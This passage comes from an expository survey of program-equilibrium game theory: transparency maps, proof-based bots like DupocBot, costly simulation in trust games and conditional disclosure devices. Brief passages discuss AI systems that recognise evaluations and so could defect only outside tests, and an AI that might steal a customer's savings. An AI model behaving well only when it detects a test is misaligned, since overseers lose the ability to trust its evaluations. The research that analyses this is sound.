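The researchers therefore added a first stage, in which each network learned to do well against both a copy of itself and a randomly generated network. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect more as it grew. When the two networks then trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs settled on partial cooperation. Across all 28 runs, the average payoff was −2.77, a little over halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The two networks' final payoffs differed by 0.04 on average, which fits the theorem about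 equal payoffs.

The 26 successful runs varied widely, and the lowest payoff among them was −4.85, barely better than mutual defection. The first stage also rewarded the networks directly for doing well with copies, which in this game means cooperating. So the experiment is evidence that some cooperation survives when each network goes on to train purely for its own payoff, but not that such training would discover cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage and quickly unlearned part of this in the second. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that learning to distinguish copies from random networks is poor preparation for distinguishing a cooperator from a skilled defector.

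### When partial information changes nothing

A difference score is only one kind of partial information. Duclaux and colleagues (2026) developed a more general model that assumes everyone knows the finite list of programs a player can submit. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program on the list. A transparency map τ determines the belief, so an agent receives τ(π) when its opponent submits program π. Someone designing the agents' environment might be able to choose the map.

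For example, suppose a map reveals only which company made the opponent. All programs from the same company then produce the same belief. If the company makes both a cooperative program and one that always defects, a player can swap the first for the second, and the other player's program can't detect the change.

Duclaux and colleagues call this an undetectable deviation. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every belief it might receive and every action it might want to take, another program gives the opponent the same belief and takes that action. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, disclosure leaves the outcomes of equilibria in which nobody randomises exactly as they were in the base game.

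The proof begins by assuming that, in some such equilibrium, Player 1 would do better with a different action, given what Player 2 does.

1. Player 1 can switch to a program that takes the better action and looks the same to Player 2.
2. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it acts as before.
3. Player 1 is therefore better off, which contradicts the assumption that this was an equilibrium.

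So each player's action must already be a best reply to the other's, and the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, programs that ignore their input preserve every Nash equilibrium of the base game, just as they do with full source code. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore remains an equilibrium under any transparency map.

The first half of the proof applies to each player separately. If only Player 1 can deviate undetectably, it must play a best reply in equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. So one opaque player is enough to rule out mutual cooperation, at least when neither player randomises.

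The theorem also explains a weakness of testing. If others know a program only from its answers to certain test inputs, it can do anything on other inputs without their noticing. Testing therefore deters defection only if the program can't distinguish the real interaction from a test. Duclaux and colleagues point out that AI systems that recognise evaluations raise this concern.

A fairly coarse signal may still be enough to keep the theorem from applying. With two actions, a player can deviate undetectably only if every program has at least one indistinguishable alternative. With eight programs, this means the signal can sort them into at most four groups. If there are five or more groups, at least one program is alone in its group, and its owner can't replace it unnoticed. Cooperation is then possible in principle, but whether it happens depends on the programs.

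### Eight programs with full information

Duclaux and colleagues tested this with eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, using payoffs of 2, 3, −1 and 0. They began with full transparency.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what its opponent does against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot |
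| OBot | Cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its own opponent |
| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects against it |

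The researchers first worked out what each program does against each of the others, which gives an eight-by-eight table of payoffs. They then used a computer to list its equilibria, including those in which players choose programs at random. There are infinitely many, but all are mixtures of 21 basic ones, which fall into three connected groups. In one group both players always cooperate, and in another both always defect. The third is a single equilibrium in which both cooperate 11/18 of the time and receive an average payoff of 1.5 each.

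DupocBot appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chooses it with probability at least 1/9. One equilibrium at this minimum is two thirds CooperateBot, two ninths TitForTatBot and one ninth DupocBot. A player who submits DefectBot against this mixture gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two, for an average of 2, the same as cooperating. OBot also averages 2, because it exploits TitForTatBot, cooperates with CooperateBot and gets nothing from DupocBot. So a small share of DupocBot can protect a large share of programs that are easy to exploit.

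A list of equilibria doesn't show which of them players are likely to reach. Duclaux and colleagues approached that question with replicator dynamics, a standard model of how successful strategies spread. Imagine a large population in which each member runs one of the programs and meets others at random. If a program makes up a share *s* of the population, the share changes at the rate

*s* × (the program's average payoff − the population's average payoff)

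In a population that is half DupocBot and half DefectBot, for instance, DupocBot meets a copy of itself half the time and averages 1, while DefectBot gets 0. DupocBot spreads because its average is above the population's average of 0.5.

All 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. In 955 of them, it survived alongside both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, because all three earn the same once no strategies remain that can exploit CooperateBot or TitForTatBot.

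Gauthier's condition helps explain why DupocBot does so well. At large enough budgets, DupocBots always recognise each other and defectors never fool them, so *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. DupocBots therefore beat defectors even when DupocBots are rare. But a small group grows slowly because its advantage is small. If 1% of a population is DupocBot and the rest is DefectBot, DupocBot's advantage is only 0.02.

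This slow growth matters when the list of programs changes. Every run ended in full cooperation when the researchers left out CupodBot, but only 97.5% did when they added two "troll" programs. One of the trolls cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, so DefectBot earns a payoff of 3 against it and DupocBot earns 0. In 23 runs, DupocBot became so rare that the population was still defecting when the simulation ended. When the researchers added two more proof-based programs, one of which cooperates with DupocBot, all 1,000 populations cooperated again.

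The results also depend on whether a proof that a search fails can fit within the budget, the same open question that affected PrudentBot. The main results assume that it can't, so DupocBot defects against DBot and EBot while they cooperate. If such proofs do fit, both programs cooperate in each of these matches, and 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 populations are still at full defection at the end. The general picture at full transparency is the same under either assumption.

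### Turning transparency down

For partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a caution level between 0 and 1. The program works out which of the possible opponents on the list it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution level. At a caution level of 0.8, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. DupocBot becomes exploitable under this rule, because it may cooperate with an opponent from the remaining 20%.

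Transparency also runs from 0 to 1. It is the fraction of an observer's uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, or 3 bits of information. If *H* is the number of bits still missing after the signal, transparency is

*t* = 1 − *H*/3

If a signal reveals only which half of the list the opponent is in, 2 bits are still missing and the transparency is one third.

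The beliefs put more probability on programs that resemble the true opponent in behaviour or in code, depending on the type of signal. With behavioural signals, resemblance depends on how many of the eight opponents two programs treat differently. DupocBot treats two opponents differently from TitForTatBot and five differently from CooperateBot, so a vague signal about DupocBot gives TitForTatBot more weight than CooperateBot. With syntactic signals, resemblance depends on how many edits it takes to turn one program's code into the other's, adjusted for length.

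The researchers varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and again computed both the equilibria and the fate of random populations. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, fully cooperative equilibria appeared, and every simulated population reached one. The lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium rose with caution:

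| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At these caution levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold, and none did below it. In the last row, DupocBot insists on certainty, so it never cooperates short of full transparency, because its belief always leaves some probability on DefectBot. Syntactic signals need less transparency than the other kind at low caution and more at 0.8 and 0.9, so whether agents know enough to cooperate depends on what their information is about as well as how much they have.

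These thresholds are what the eight programs need, and other programs may need less. The transparency measure treats a signal as a single program drawn at random from the belief, but the programs receive the whole belief. At any transparency above 0, each of the eight possible opponents produces a slightly different belief, so a program given the transparency map could identify its opponent exactly. The eight programs can't, because they only add up probabilities and compare the total with the caution level. Every program in a run also has the same caution level, so a player can't try to gain by submitting a more cautious version.

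Whether there is a single sharp threshold also depends on the open question about proofs. If proofs of failed searches do fit within the budget, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But at the higher caution levels, fully cooperative equilibria also appear over some ranges of low transparency, then disappear as transparency rises and return when it is higher still.

Duclaux and colleagues conclude that limiting what agents can learn about each other may help prevent collusion, but they have no general proof that more transparency leads to more cooperation. Transparency can help programs detect a deviation, but it also changes the beliefs they act on, so it may change how they behave when nobody has deviated.

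The main results have small exceptions. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, partly cooperative equilibria exist at transparencies from 0.13 to 0.15. Populations in this range keep cycling among four programs, and mutual cooperation occurs about a fifth of the time. At a transparency of 0.2, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome left.

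## What happens when only one agent's strategy can be seen?

Disclosure is often one-sided. A developer can publish an agent's code or let outsiders test it, while the people and programs that deal with the agent reveal nothing about their own strategies. Unlike with the mutual simulation and two-sided signals of earlier sections, the observer hasn't committed to a rule, so it does whatever is best for itself given what it has learned. Whether the visible agent benefits depends largely on whether it needs to be believed or to be unpredictable.

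### Visible commitments and hidden coins

Two firms are deciding how much to produce. The payoffs come from an example in Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995), with the leader's first:

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader produces a normal amount** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If neither firm sees the other's choice, the leader produces a normal amount, because that pays it 1 more than producing a lot, whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is to do the same, so each gets 4. Now suppose the leader chooses first, the follower sees its choice, and the leader can't change it. If the leader produces a lot, the follower does best by producing little, so the leader gets 5 and the follower gets 2. The leader gains from being seen, and the follower would be better off if it couldn't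 see the leader's choice. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed such markets in 1934.

Visibility has the opposite effect in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and Player 1 wins 1 from Player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If both choose at random, each averages 0. But if Player 1 sees Player 2's coin before choosing, Player 2 loses every time.

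But Player 1 gains nothing from learning only that Player 2 will flip a fair coin. A leader is therefore in a much stronger position if it can show its probabilities while hiding each random draw. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove that such a leader can do at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment. This is because the leader can always commit to its own strategy from that equilibrium, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) explain in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*. A leader that must commit to a single action doesn't have this guarantee.

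Security planning uses the same distinction. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) discusses models in which an attacker can watch a defender repeatedly and learn how often it takes each action, but still doesn't know what the defender will do on the day of the attack.

### A trust game with a price on checking

Looking usually costs something. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, studies games in which Player 1 can pay a cost *c* to simulate Player 2 and learn its action before choosing a reply. Player 2 can't tell whether this has happened. A small trust game shows how it works:

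| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 trusts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 simulates** | 1 − *c*, 1 | −*c*, 0 |

In the last row, Player 1 trusts if the simulation shows cooperation and walks away if it shows betrayal.

Without that row, Player 1 never trusts Player 2, because Player 2 would do better by betraying that trust. Player 1 walks away instead, and both get 0.

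When Player 1 can check Player 2's strategy by simulating it, the equilibrium with trust requires both players to randomise. If Player 2 always cooperated, Player 1 would learn nothing new from checking and would only lower its payoff by doing so, so it would trust without checking. Player 2 would then do better by betraying.

Let Player 2 cooperate with probability *q*. Player 1 expects *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from trusting blindly and *q* − *c* from simulating. It will mix the two only if they pay the same:

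2*q* − 1 = *q* − *c*, or *q* = 1 − *c*

Let Player 1 simulate with probability *s* and otherwise trust blindly. Player 2 gets 1 by cooperating. By betraying, it gets 2 when Player 1 doesn't check and 0 when it does, so it is indifferent when

1 = 2(1 − *s*), or *s* = 1/2

With *c* = 0.1, Player 2 cooperates 90% of the time and Player 1 checks half the time. Player 1's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.8, and Player 2's rises from 0 to 1. Player 1 catches half of the betrayals and suffers the other half, so it is betrayed without catching it in 5% of all games.

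Some betrayal has to remain because catching it is the only benefit of checking. A check saves Player 1 a loss of 1 whenever Player 2 was going to betray, so it is worth 1 − *q* on average. In equilibrium, this has to equal the cost of checking. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, the value of the information equals its cost whenever the simulator checks only some of the time.

Lowering the simulation cost *c* doesn't make Player 1 simulate more often. If *c* falls to 0.01, Player 1 still simulates half the time, because that rate keeps Player 2 indifferent between cooperating and betraying, but Player 2 betrays only 1% of the time. Player 1 simulates more often when Player 2 has more to gain from betrayal. In the original version of the game, a company's AI offers to manage a customer's savings, and the company would make $150,000 by stealing or $25,000 by cooperating, so the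 customer has to simulate the AI five times in six.

The old equilibrium also survives whenever simulation has a positive cost. If Player 2 always betrays, Player 1 gains nothing by paying 0.1 for a simulation that only confirms this, so it walks away. Paying Player 1 to simulate would remove this equilibrium in theory, because simulating would then always be its best choice. In practice, as *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* points out, Player 1 would be tempted to put less effort into the simulation and keep some of the money.

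### Who gains from simulation?

The trust game belongs to a wider class that Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the base game if Player 2 could openly commit to a single action. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulating reduces Player 1's payoff by a small enough amount, the game with simulation has an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than any in the base game. The proof assumes that Player 1 never has two equally good replies that give Player 2 different payoffs. So simulation helps when the only obstacle is that Player 1 can't trust Player 2, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will find the better equilibrium.

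Simulation harms both players when cooperation depends on keeping something secret. In one example, two players can start a business that earns each of them 100. Player 2 then puts its share in an account protected by a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess sends Player 1 to jail, so without simulation Player 1 never tries to steal the money. If Player 1 can easily simulate Player 2, it can learn the password first. Player 2 foresees this and turns down the business, so neither earns the 100.

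In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can never hurt the simulator or help the player it simulates. Matching pennies is the extreme case. In other games, being able to simulate can hurt the simulator, even when simulation is free and voluntary. In one example, the simulator gets 2 in the base game, but free simulation adds an equilibrium in which it gets only 1. The other player knows that it may be simulated, so it can act as a Stackelberg leader, committing to a strategy to which the simulator then responds. In some games, both players do best when simulation costs something but not too much.

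Simulation can also reduce the computation needed to find a game's equilibria. If the payoffs contain no ties and simulating deducts only a little from the simulator's payoff, each player in equilibrium either picks one action or randomizes between two options. A computer can then find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. Many natural games do contain ties, including the trust game above, where walking away always gives a payoff of 0. When ties are allowed, a game with simulation can be as hard to solve as any other game. It is also co-NP-hard in general to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the old ones, which means that computer scientists don't expect any method to be fast in every case.

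### When the visible agent has a private coin

So far, simulating Player 2 has revealed the exact action it will take. But if Player 2 chooses using random numbers that nobody else can predict, a simulation reveals only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* shows that this is enough to destroy trust in a game like the one above.

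Suppose Player 2's program cooperates with probability *x*. If Player 1 simulates it, Player 1 will trust it as long as 2*x* − 1 is at least 0, which means *x* ≥ 1/2. (The paper assumes that Player 1 breaks ties in Player 2's favour.) A trusted Player 2 gets

*x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 2 − *x*

which is larger the less it cooperates. So Player 2 replaces any more cooperative program with one that cooperates exactly half the time. Trusting that program is worth 0 to Player 1, which doesn't cover the cost of having simulated it. Player 1 therefore never simulates, and the players are back in the game without trust.

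Player 1's problem is that it can't commit to being strict. If it could commit to checking every time and trusting only a program that always cooperates, Player 2 would submit such a program, and the payoffs would be 0.9 and 1. CliqueBot and FairBot have this kind of strictness built in.

Cooperation can return if Player 1 has an option between full trust and none. The paper's example involves Alice, who can lend Bob's robot money on these terms, in thousands of dollars with Alice's payoff first:

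| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partly | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Once Alice has simulated the robot, she prefers full trust to partial trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. At that level, Bob's expected payoff is about 29. If he makes the robot any less reliable, Alice switches to partial trust and it drops to about 12. So he has a reason to stop at 88%, where full trust is still worth almost 6 to Alice.

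In one equilibrium with a simulation cost of 2, Bob sends the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without simulating. Her expected payoff is about 3.4, and Bob's is about 17.2. As before, simulating is worthwhile for Alice because Bob occasionally betrays her.

This works only if the robot can't tell how much Alice trusts it. The paper proves that simulating probabilities never produces an equilibrium better for both players when the simulated agent sees the other's action before choosing its own. Simulating probabilities can help when the players also have to coordinate on one of several deals. Player 2 then mostly offers the deal Player 1 likes best but occasionally switches to its own favourite, which gives Player 1 a reason to simulate.

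Private randomness can sometimes help cooperation. In the business example, Player 2's program could generate the password at random, so a simulation that revealed only probabilities wouldn't help a thief. The paper uses this idea to construct games in which simulating probabilities makes both players better off while simulating exact actions doesn't.

### A slightly blurred view

Commitment can also fail because the follower might misread the leader's action. Bagwell showed that, in the example of the two firms, the leader's advantage disappears even when the follower sees a signal of the leader's output that is right 99% of the time, at least if neither firm randomises.

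If the leader is certain to produce a lot, the follower knows this without looking. A signal of normal output must be a mistake, so the follower ignores it and produces little. But then the leader could produce a normal amount and get 6 instead of 5, because the follower would treat the true signal as a mistake too. So there is no equilibrium in which the leader always produces a lot. The only equilibrium without randomising is the old one, in which both produce a normal amount and the follower ignores the signal. The argument holds even if the signal is right 99.9999% of the time.

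Noise did less damage in the previous section's similarity games. Both agents in those games were committed to policies that responded to a noisy reading, while Bagwell's follower is free to ignore the signal.

The reply came from van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, who showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. When the noise is small, the game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. Write ε for the chance that the signal is wrong. In this equilibrium, the leader produces a lot with probability 1 − ε. A signal of normal output is then equally likely to be true or mistaken, which leaves the follower indifferent about how to respond. The follower produces little after a signal of high output. After a signal of normal output, it produces little with probability

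(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε)

which leaves the leader indifferent as well. With ε = 0.01, the leader produces a lot 99% of the time and expects 4.99, almost the full 5. Like the second player in the trust game, the leader has to deviate now and then, or the follower would have no reason to pay attention.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's example at different levels of signal accuracy. The equilibrium with high commitment exists as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time. At 99% accuracy, there is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely produces a lot. When the signal is noisy, commitment therefore depends on which equilibrium the players select. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that favors the equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome, but players needn't follow it.

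A similar problem arises when the follower incurs a cost to observe the leader. Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that in many standard games, even a small cost gives both players the same payoffs as if the leader's action were hidden. This isn't true of every game. If seeing the leader's output reduces the follower's payoff by 0.1 in Bagwell's table, there is an equilibrium in which the leader produces a lot 90% of the time, the follower looks half the time, and the leader still gets 5. Morgan and Vardy also found that commitment regains its value if players are less than perfectly rational.

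People seem to keep most of the leader's advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students in Berlin play a game much like Bagwell's for five rounds, with a new partner each time. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who chose the Stackelberg action rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that no leaders will choose that action, while the mixed equilibrium predicts that 99% will with 1% noise and 90% will with 10% noise.

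The followers fit the mixed equilibrium less well. In that equilibrium, followers disregard 49% of the signals that the leader hasn't committed when noise is 1%, and about 38% when it is 10%. Across the two noisy versions, they disregarded only 11 of 66 such signals. Most followers believed the signals they saw, which gave leaders even more reason to commit.

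## Will agents reveal private information in order to cooperate?

An agent can publish a decision rule such as "cooperate if the other side does" without revealing its type (its strength, costs or preferences). Private information can block cooperation even between agents that read and enforce each other's rules, because they must also agree on a deal, and each may get better terms by misstating its type. For example, a seller may claim to value a painting more than it does, and a buyer may claim to value it less. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap, no voluntary and unsubsidised arrangement based on such claims can ensure that every worthwhile sale happens.

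### When silence is informative

Being able to prove private information can change this. Suppose a seller has a machine that is equally likely to be worth 10, 20, 30 or 40. Only the seller knows the value, and the seller can prove it at no cost. Buyers pay what they expect the machine to be worth.

If no seller proved anything, buyers would pay the average, 25. A seller whose machine is worth 40 does better by proving it. Buyers then know that a silent seller's machine is worth at most 30 and pay only 20 for it, so a seller whose machine is worth 30 proves it too. That lowers the price of an unproven machine to 15, and a seller whose machine is worth 20 also proves it. Only the seller of the worst machine stays silent, so buyers can tell what that machine is worth. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published foundational results on it in 1981.

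Unravelling stops early if proof is expensive. When proof costs 6, sellers of the two best machines still disclose, but a seller with a machine worth 20 would net 14 by proving its value and 15 by staying silent. Unravelling also stops early if buyers aren't sure that the seller can prove anything. If half of all sellers have no proof, a silent seller may be one of them, so buyers pay about 21.7 for an unproven machine, and a seller who could prove a value of 20 stays silent.

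The argument also relies on every seller wanting buyers to think its machine is worth more. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet showed in 2014 that full unravelling is guaranteed if there is no circle of types in which each would like to pass for the next. An army hiding in the north and an army hiding in the south form such a circle, because each would like its enemy to think it is in the other place. Neither gains by revealing its position, so the enemy can't infer an army's position from its silence.

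### A strong country with a weak point

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a war that happens because a country can't prove one fact without revealing another. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of disputed territory, and they fight if Country 2 refuses. Say the territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance the army is strong.

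A strong Country 2 expects 0.7 from war, so it rejects anything less, while a weak one accepts 0.1. Country 1 could offer 0.7, which either would accept, and keep 0.3. If it offers 0.1 instead, it keeps 0.9 when Country 2 is weak and expects 0.1 from war when Country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.7. So it makes the low offer, and the countries fight whenever Country 2 is strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) give the general condition for war in a longer version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*. With these numbers, Country 1 makes the low offer and risks war whenever it thinks Country 2 is less than 75% likely to be strong.

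Country 2 could invite inspectors to see its army, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is vulnerable. If Country 1 launched a sneak attack on that place, it would gain 0.15 and Country 2 would lose 0.2. If it attacked the wrong place, it would lose 0.2, so it won't guess. After an inspection, however, Country 1 would offer a strong Country 2 the least it would accept, 0.7, and then attack, leaving it with 0.5. A strong Country 2 does better by refusing the inspection and fighting, which gives it 0.7. Country 1 therefore can't treat a refusal as a sign of weakness, because a strong country would refuse too.

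### Disclosure with conditions attached

Both countries could gain if Country 2 allowed the inspection only after Country 1 had bound itself to offer a good share and not to exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a share equal to Country 2's chance of winning. A strong Country 2 would then get 0.8 instead of the 0.7 it would get from war, and Country 1 would get 0.2 instead of 0.1.

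Their conditional disclosure device makes this possible. After learning its own type, each player submits a device containing two rules. The disclosure rule uses the other players' devices to determine which of them learn the player's type. The response rule selects an action based on the other devices, any types they have disclosed, and a random signal that everyone can see. As in the commitment folk theorem for known payoffs, the rules depend on the other devices themselves, not on the choices those devices produce.

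DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these devices. Take a list that gives the expected payoff of every type of every player. The list describes an equilibrium of the device game exactly when it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, meaning that some plan produces those payoffs. The plan may depend on everyone's true types and on the random signal.
- It is interim individually rational, meaning that it gives every type at least its punishment payoff. For each player, the others must have a single punishment plan that holds all of that player's types to their listed payoffs or less, however well the player responds. The punishers may use one another's types but not the deviator's, and the deviator doesn't know theirs.

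Country 2 can punish Country 1 by rejecting every offer, which leaves Country 1 with 0.55 on average. Country 1 can punish Country 2 by offering nothing and attacking one of the two places at random, which leaves a strong Country 2 with 0.6 and a weak one with 0. If Country 2 gets a share equal to its chance of winning, Country 1 gets 0.65 on average, and both a strong and a weak Country 2 get more than they would if punished. This division can therefore be an equilibrium.

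But Country 1 would have averaged 0.7 if nobody had devices. The theorem compares an agreement with punishment, and punishment may be much worse than what would otherwise have happened, so some equilibria leave a player worse off than it would be without devices. A different split solves the problem here. If a weak Country 2 gets only the 0.1 it would have accepted anyway, Country 1 averages 0.725 and nobody is worse off.

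### Why the agreement holds

The proof uses a device that discloses its owner's type only to players who have submitted the agreed device. If everyone has submitted it, the device carries out the plan. Otherwise, it carries out a punishment.

1. If everyone submits the agreed device, they all learn each other's types, so they can carry out the plan.
2. If one player submits something else, the others still disclose to each other and can coordinate the punishment. They disclose nothing to the deviator.
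3. The deviator therefore gets at most its punishment payoff, which is no more than the agreement offered.

Conversely, no equilibrium can give any type of a player less than it could get by opting out and choosing its action freely. The other players' devices can detect that the player has opted out but not which action it will take, so they respond the same way whatever its type. Each type can then make its best reply to that response.

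The agreement holds only if a country that deviates doesn't learn the other's private information. If Country 2 let the inspectors in unconditionally, Country 1 could submit a device that attacks the weak point. Country 2 would punish it by rejecting every offer, but Country 1 would still average 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.7, more than the 0.65 it gets from the agreement. The contracts that Peters and Szentes studied support fewer outcomes because they reveal types unconditionally.

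### What proof adds to commitment

In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) had proved a similar theorem for players who can bind themselves but can't prove their types. Her equilibrium payoffs must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no type would gain if the agreement treated it as another type. Country 2's fair share isn't incentive compatible, because a weak country gets 0.2 by telling the truth and 0.8 by claiming to be strong.

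If claims can't be checked, an agreement that always keeps the peace has to give a strong and a weak Country 2 the same share. A strong Country 2 needs at least 0.6, but Country 1 can give up at most 0.45, since it gets 0.55 even when punished. Commitment alone therefore can't prevent war here. It could if Country 1 thought Country 2 was at least 50% likely to have a strong army, because punishment would then leave Country 1 with 0.4 or less.

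DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem doesn't need the condition because their plan depends on the type a player has disclosed, and the model rules out false disclosures. A weak country would still like others to treat it as strong, but it can't make them. If it refuses to disclose, it has submitted a different device, and the others punish it.

Proof can also matter when the private information isn't dangerous. DiGiovanni and Clifton take an example from Kovenock, Morath and Münster in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be any number *s* between 0 and 1, and each can disclose its value for free. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses, and each bids *s*²/2 and gets an average payoff of 1/6. If both agreed to bid nothing and toss a coin for the prize, they would average 1/4 each without needing to know each other's values.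 If they disclosed their values and let the firm with the higher one win with a token bid, they would average nearly 1/3 each. This last agreement requires proof because otherwise both firms would claim a high value. It would also cut the auctioneer's average revenue from 1/3 to almost nothing.

### A program that discloses

The device in the proof recognises only exact copies of the agreed devices, so it is as brittle as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also wrote a program that evaluates other programs by their behaviour. It extends Oesterheld's ε-grounded program, which usually simulates its opponent but sometimes cooperates without running the simulation.

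The new program has to decide both whom to tell its type and how to act. It usually simulates the other programs to see whether they disclose their types and carry out their parts of the plan. If they all do, it follows the plan, and otherwise it punishes. After simulating them, it discloses its type to another player only if that player discloses in return and either follows the plan or joins in a justified punishment. With probability ε, it discloses without checking.

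All the programs receive the same random numbers, one for each level of simulation, so copies at the same level all stop checking at the same time. A program can read the numbers for its own level and the next, but it can't determine which level it is on, so it can't behave well only in simulations.

The simulations are certain to end once two numbers in a row fall below ε. With ε = 0.05, this takes 420 levels on average. Even with only two players, each run can start two more, so nobody could run these programs without storing and reusing results.

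Two programs of this kind always carry out the plan, but they form only an approximate equilibrium, because a deviator sometimes escapes punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that it gains at most

(1/(1 − ε)² − 1) × the highest payoff in the game

which is about 11% of that payoff when ε = 0.05 and 2% when ε = 0.01. The lower value raises the average depth to 10,100 levels. The program may also reveal its owner's secret to a hostile player with probability ε, and it occasionally punishes a player who would have cooperated, because it has to cut some simulations short.

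### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that types are verifiable, but in software, making them verifiable can conflict with keeping them private. An agent that shows its source code to prove its decision rule may reveal its type before the other side has disclosed anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the decision rule in a separate module, but a neural network may not separate into modules this way. They also suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

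The players must also start with the same beliefs about each other's types. For example, a deal might give Country 2 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.35 if it is weak. If Country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that the army is strong, it expects about 0.56 from the deal and 0.55 from being punished, so it accepts. At 10%, it expects about 0.62 from the deal and 0.64 from being punished, so it refuses. If Country 2 misjudged Country 1's beliefs, it could propose this deal and end up at war.

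Shared randomness is easy to arrange for the basic devices, since the players can all use a natural source that none of them controls. It is harder for the program, which needs a system that tracks every simulation and gives each one the right random numbers without revealing that simulation's level. A player who could tamper with this system could escape punishment.

It also matters that the players submit their devices simultaneously and can't withdraw them after learning each other's types. *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games* (Forges, 2016) considers contracts that players can still reject after exchanging information. If Country 1 could back out after the inspection, it could attack the weak point it had just learned about, so Country 2 would again refuse to let the inspectors in.

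Repeating the game isn't always a substitute for these devices. For a class of games that includes public good games, *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* shows that every equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game gives the same payoffs as an equilibrium in which the players reveal their types completely. But some of these repeated games have no equilibrium, even though players who could make binding agreements would have a solution.

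DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency and commitment their theorem requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible.

### Showing part of a secret

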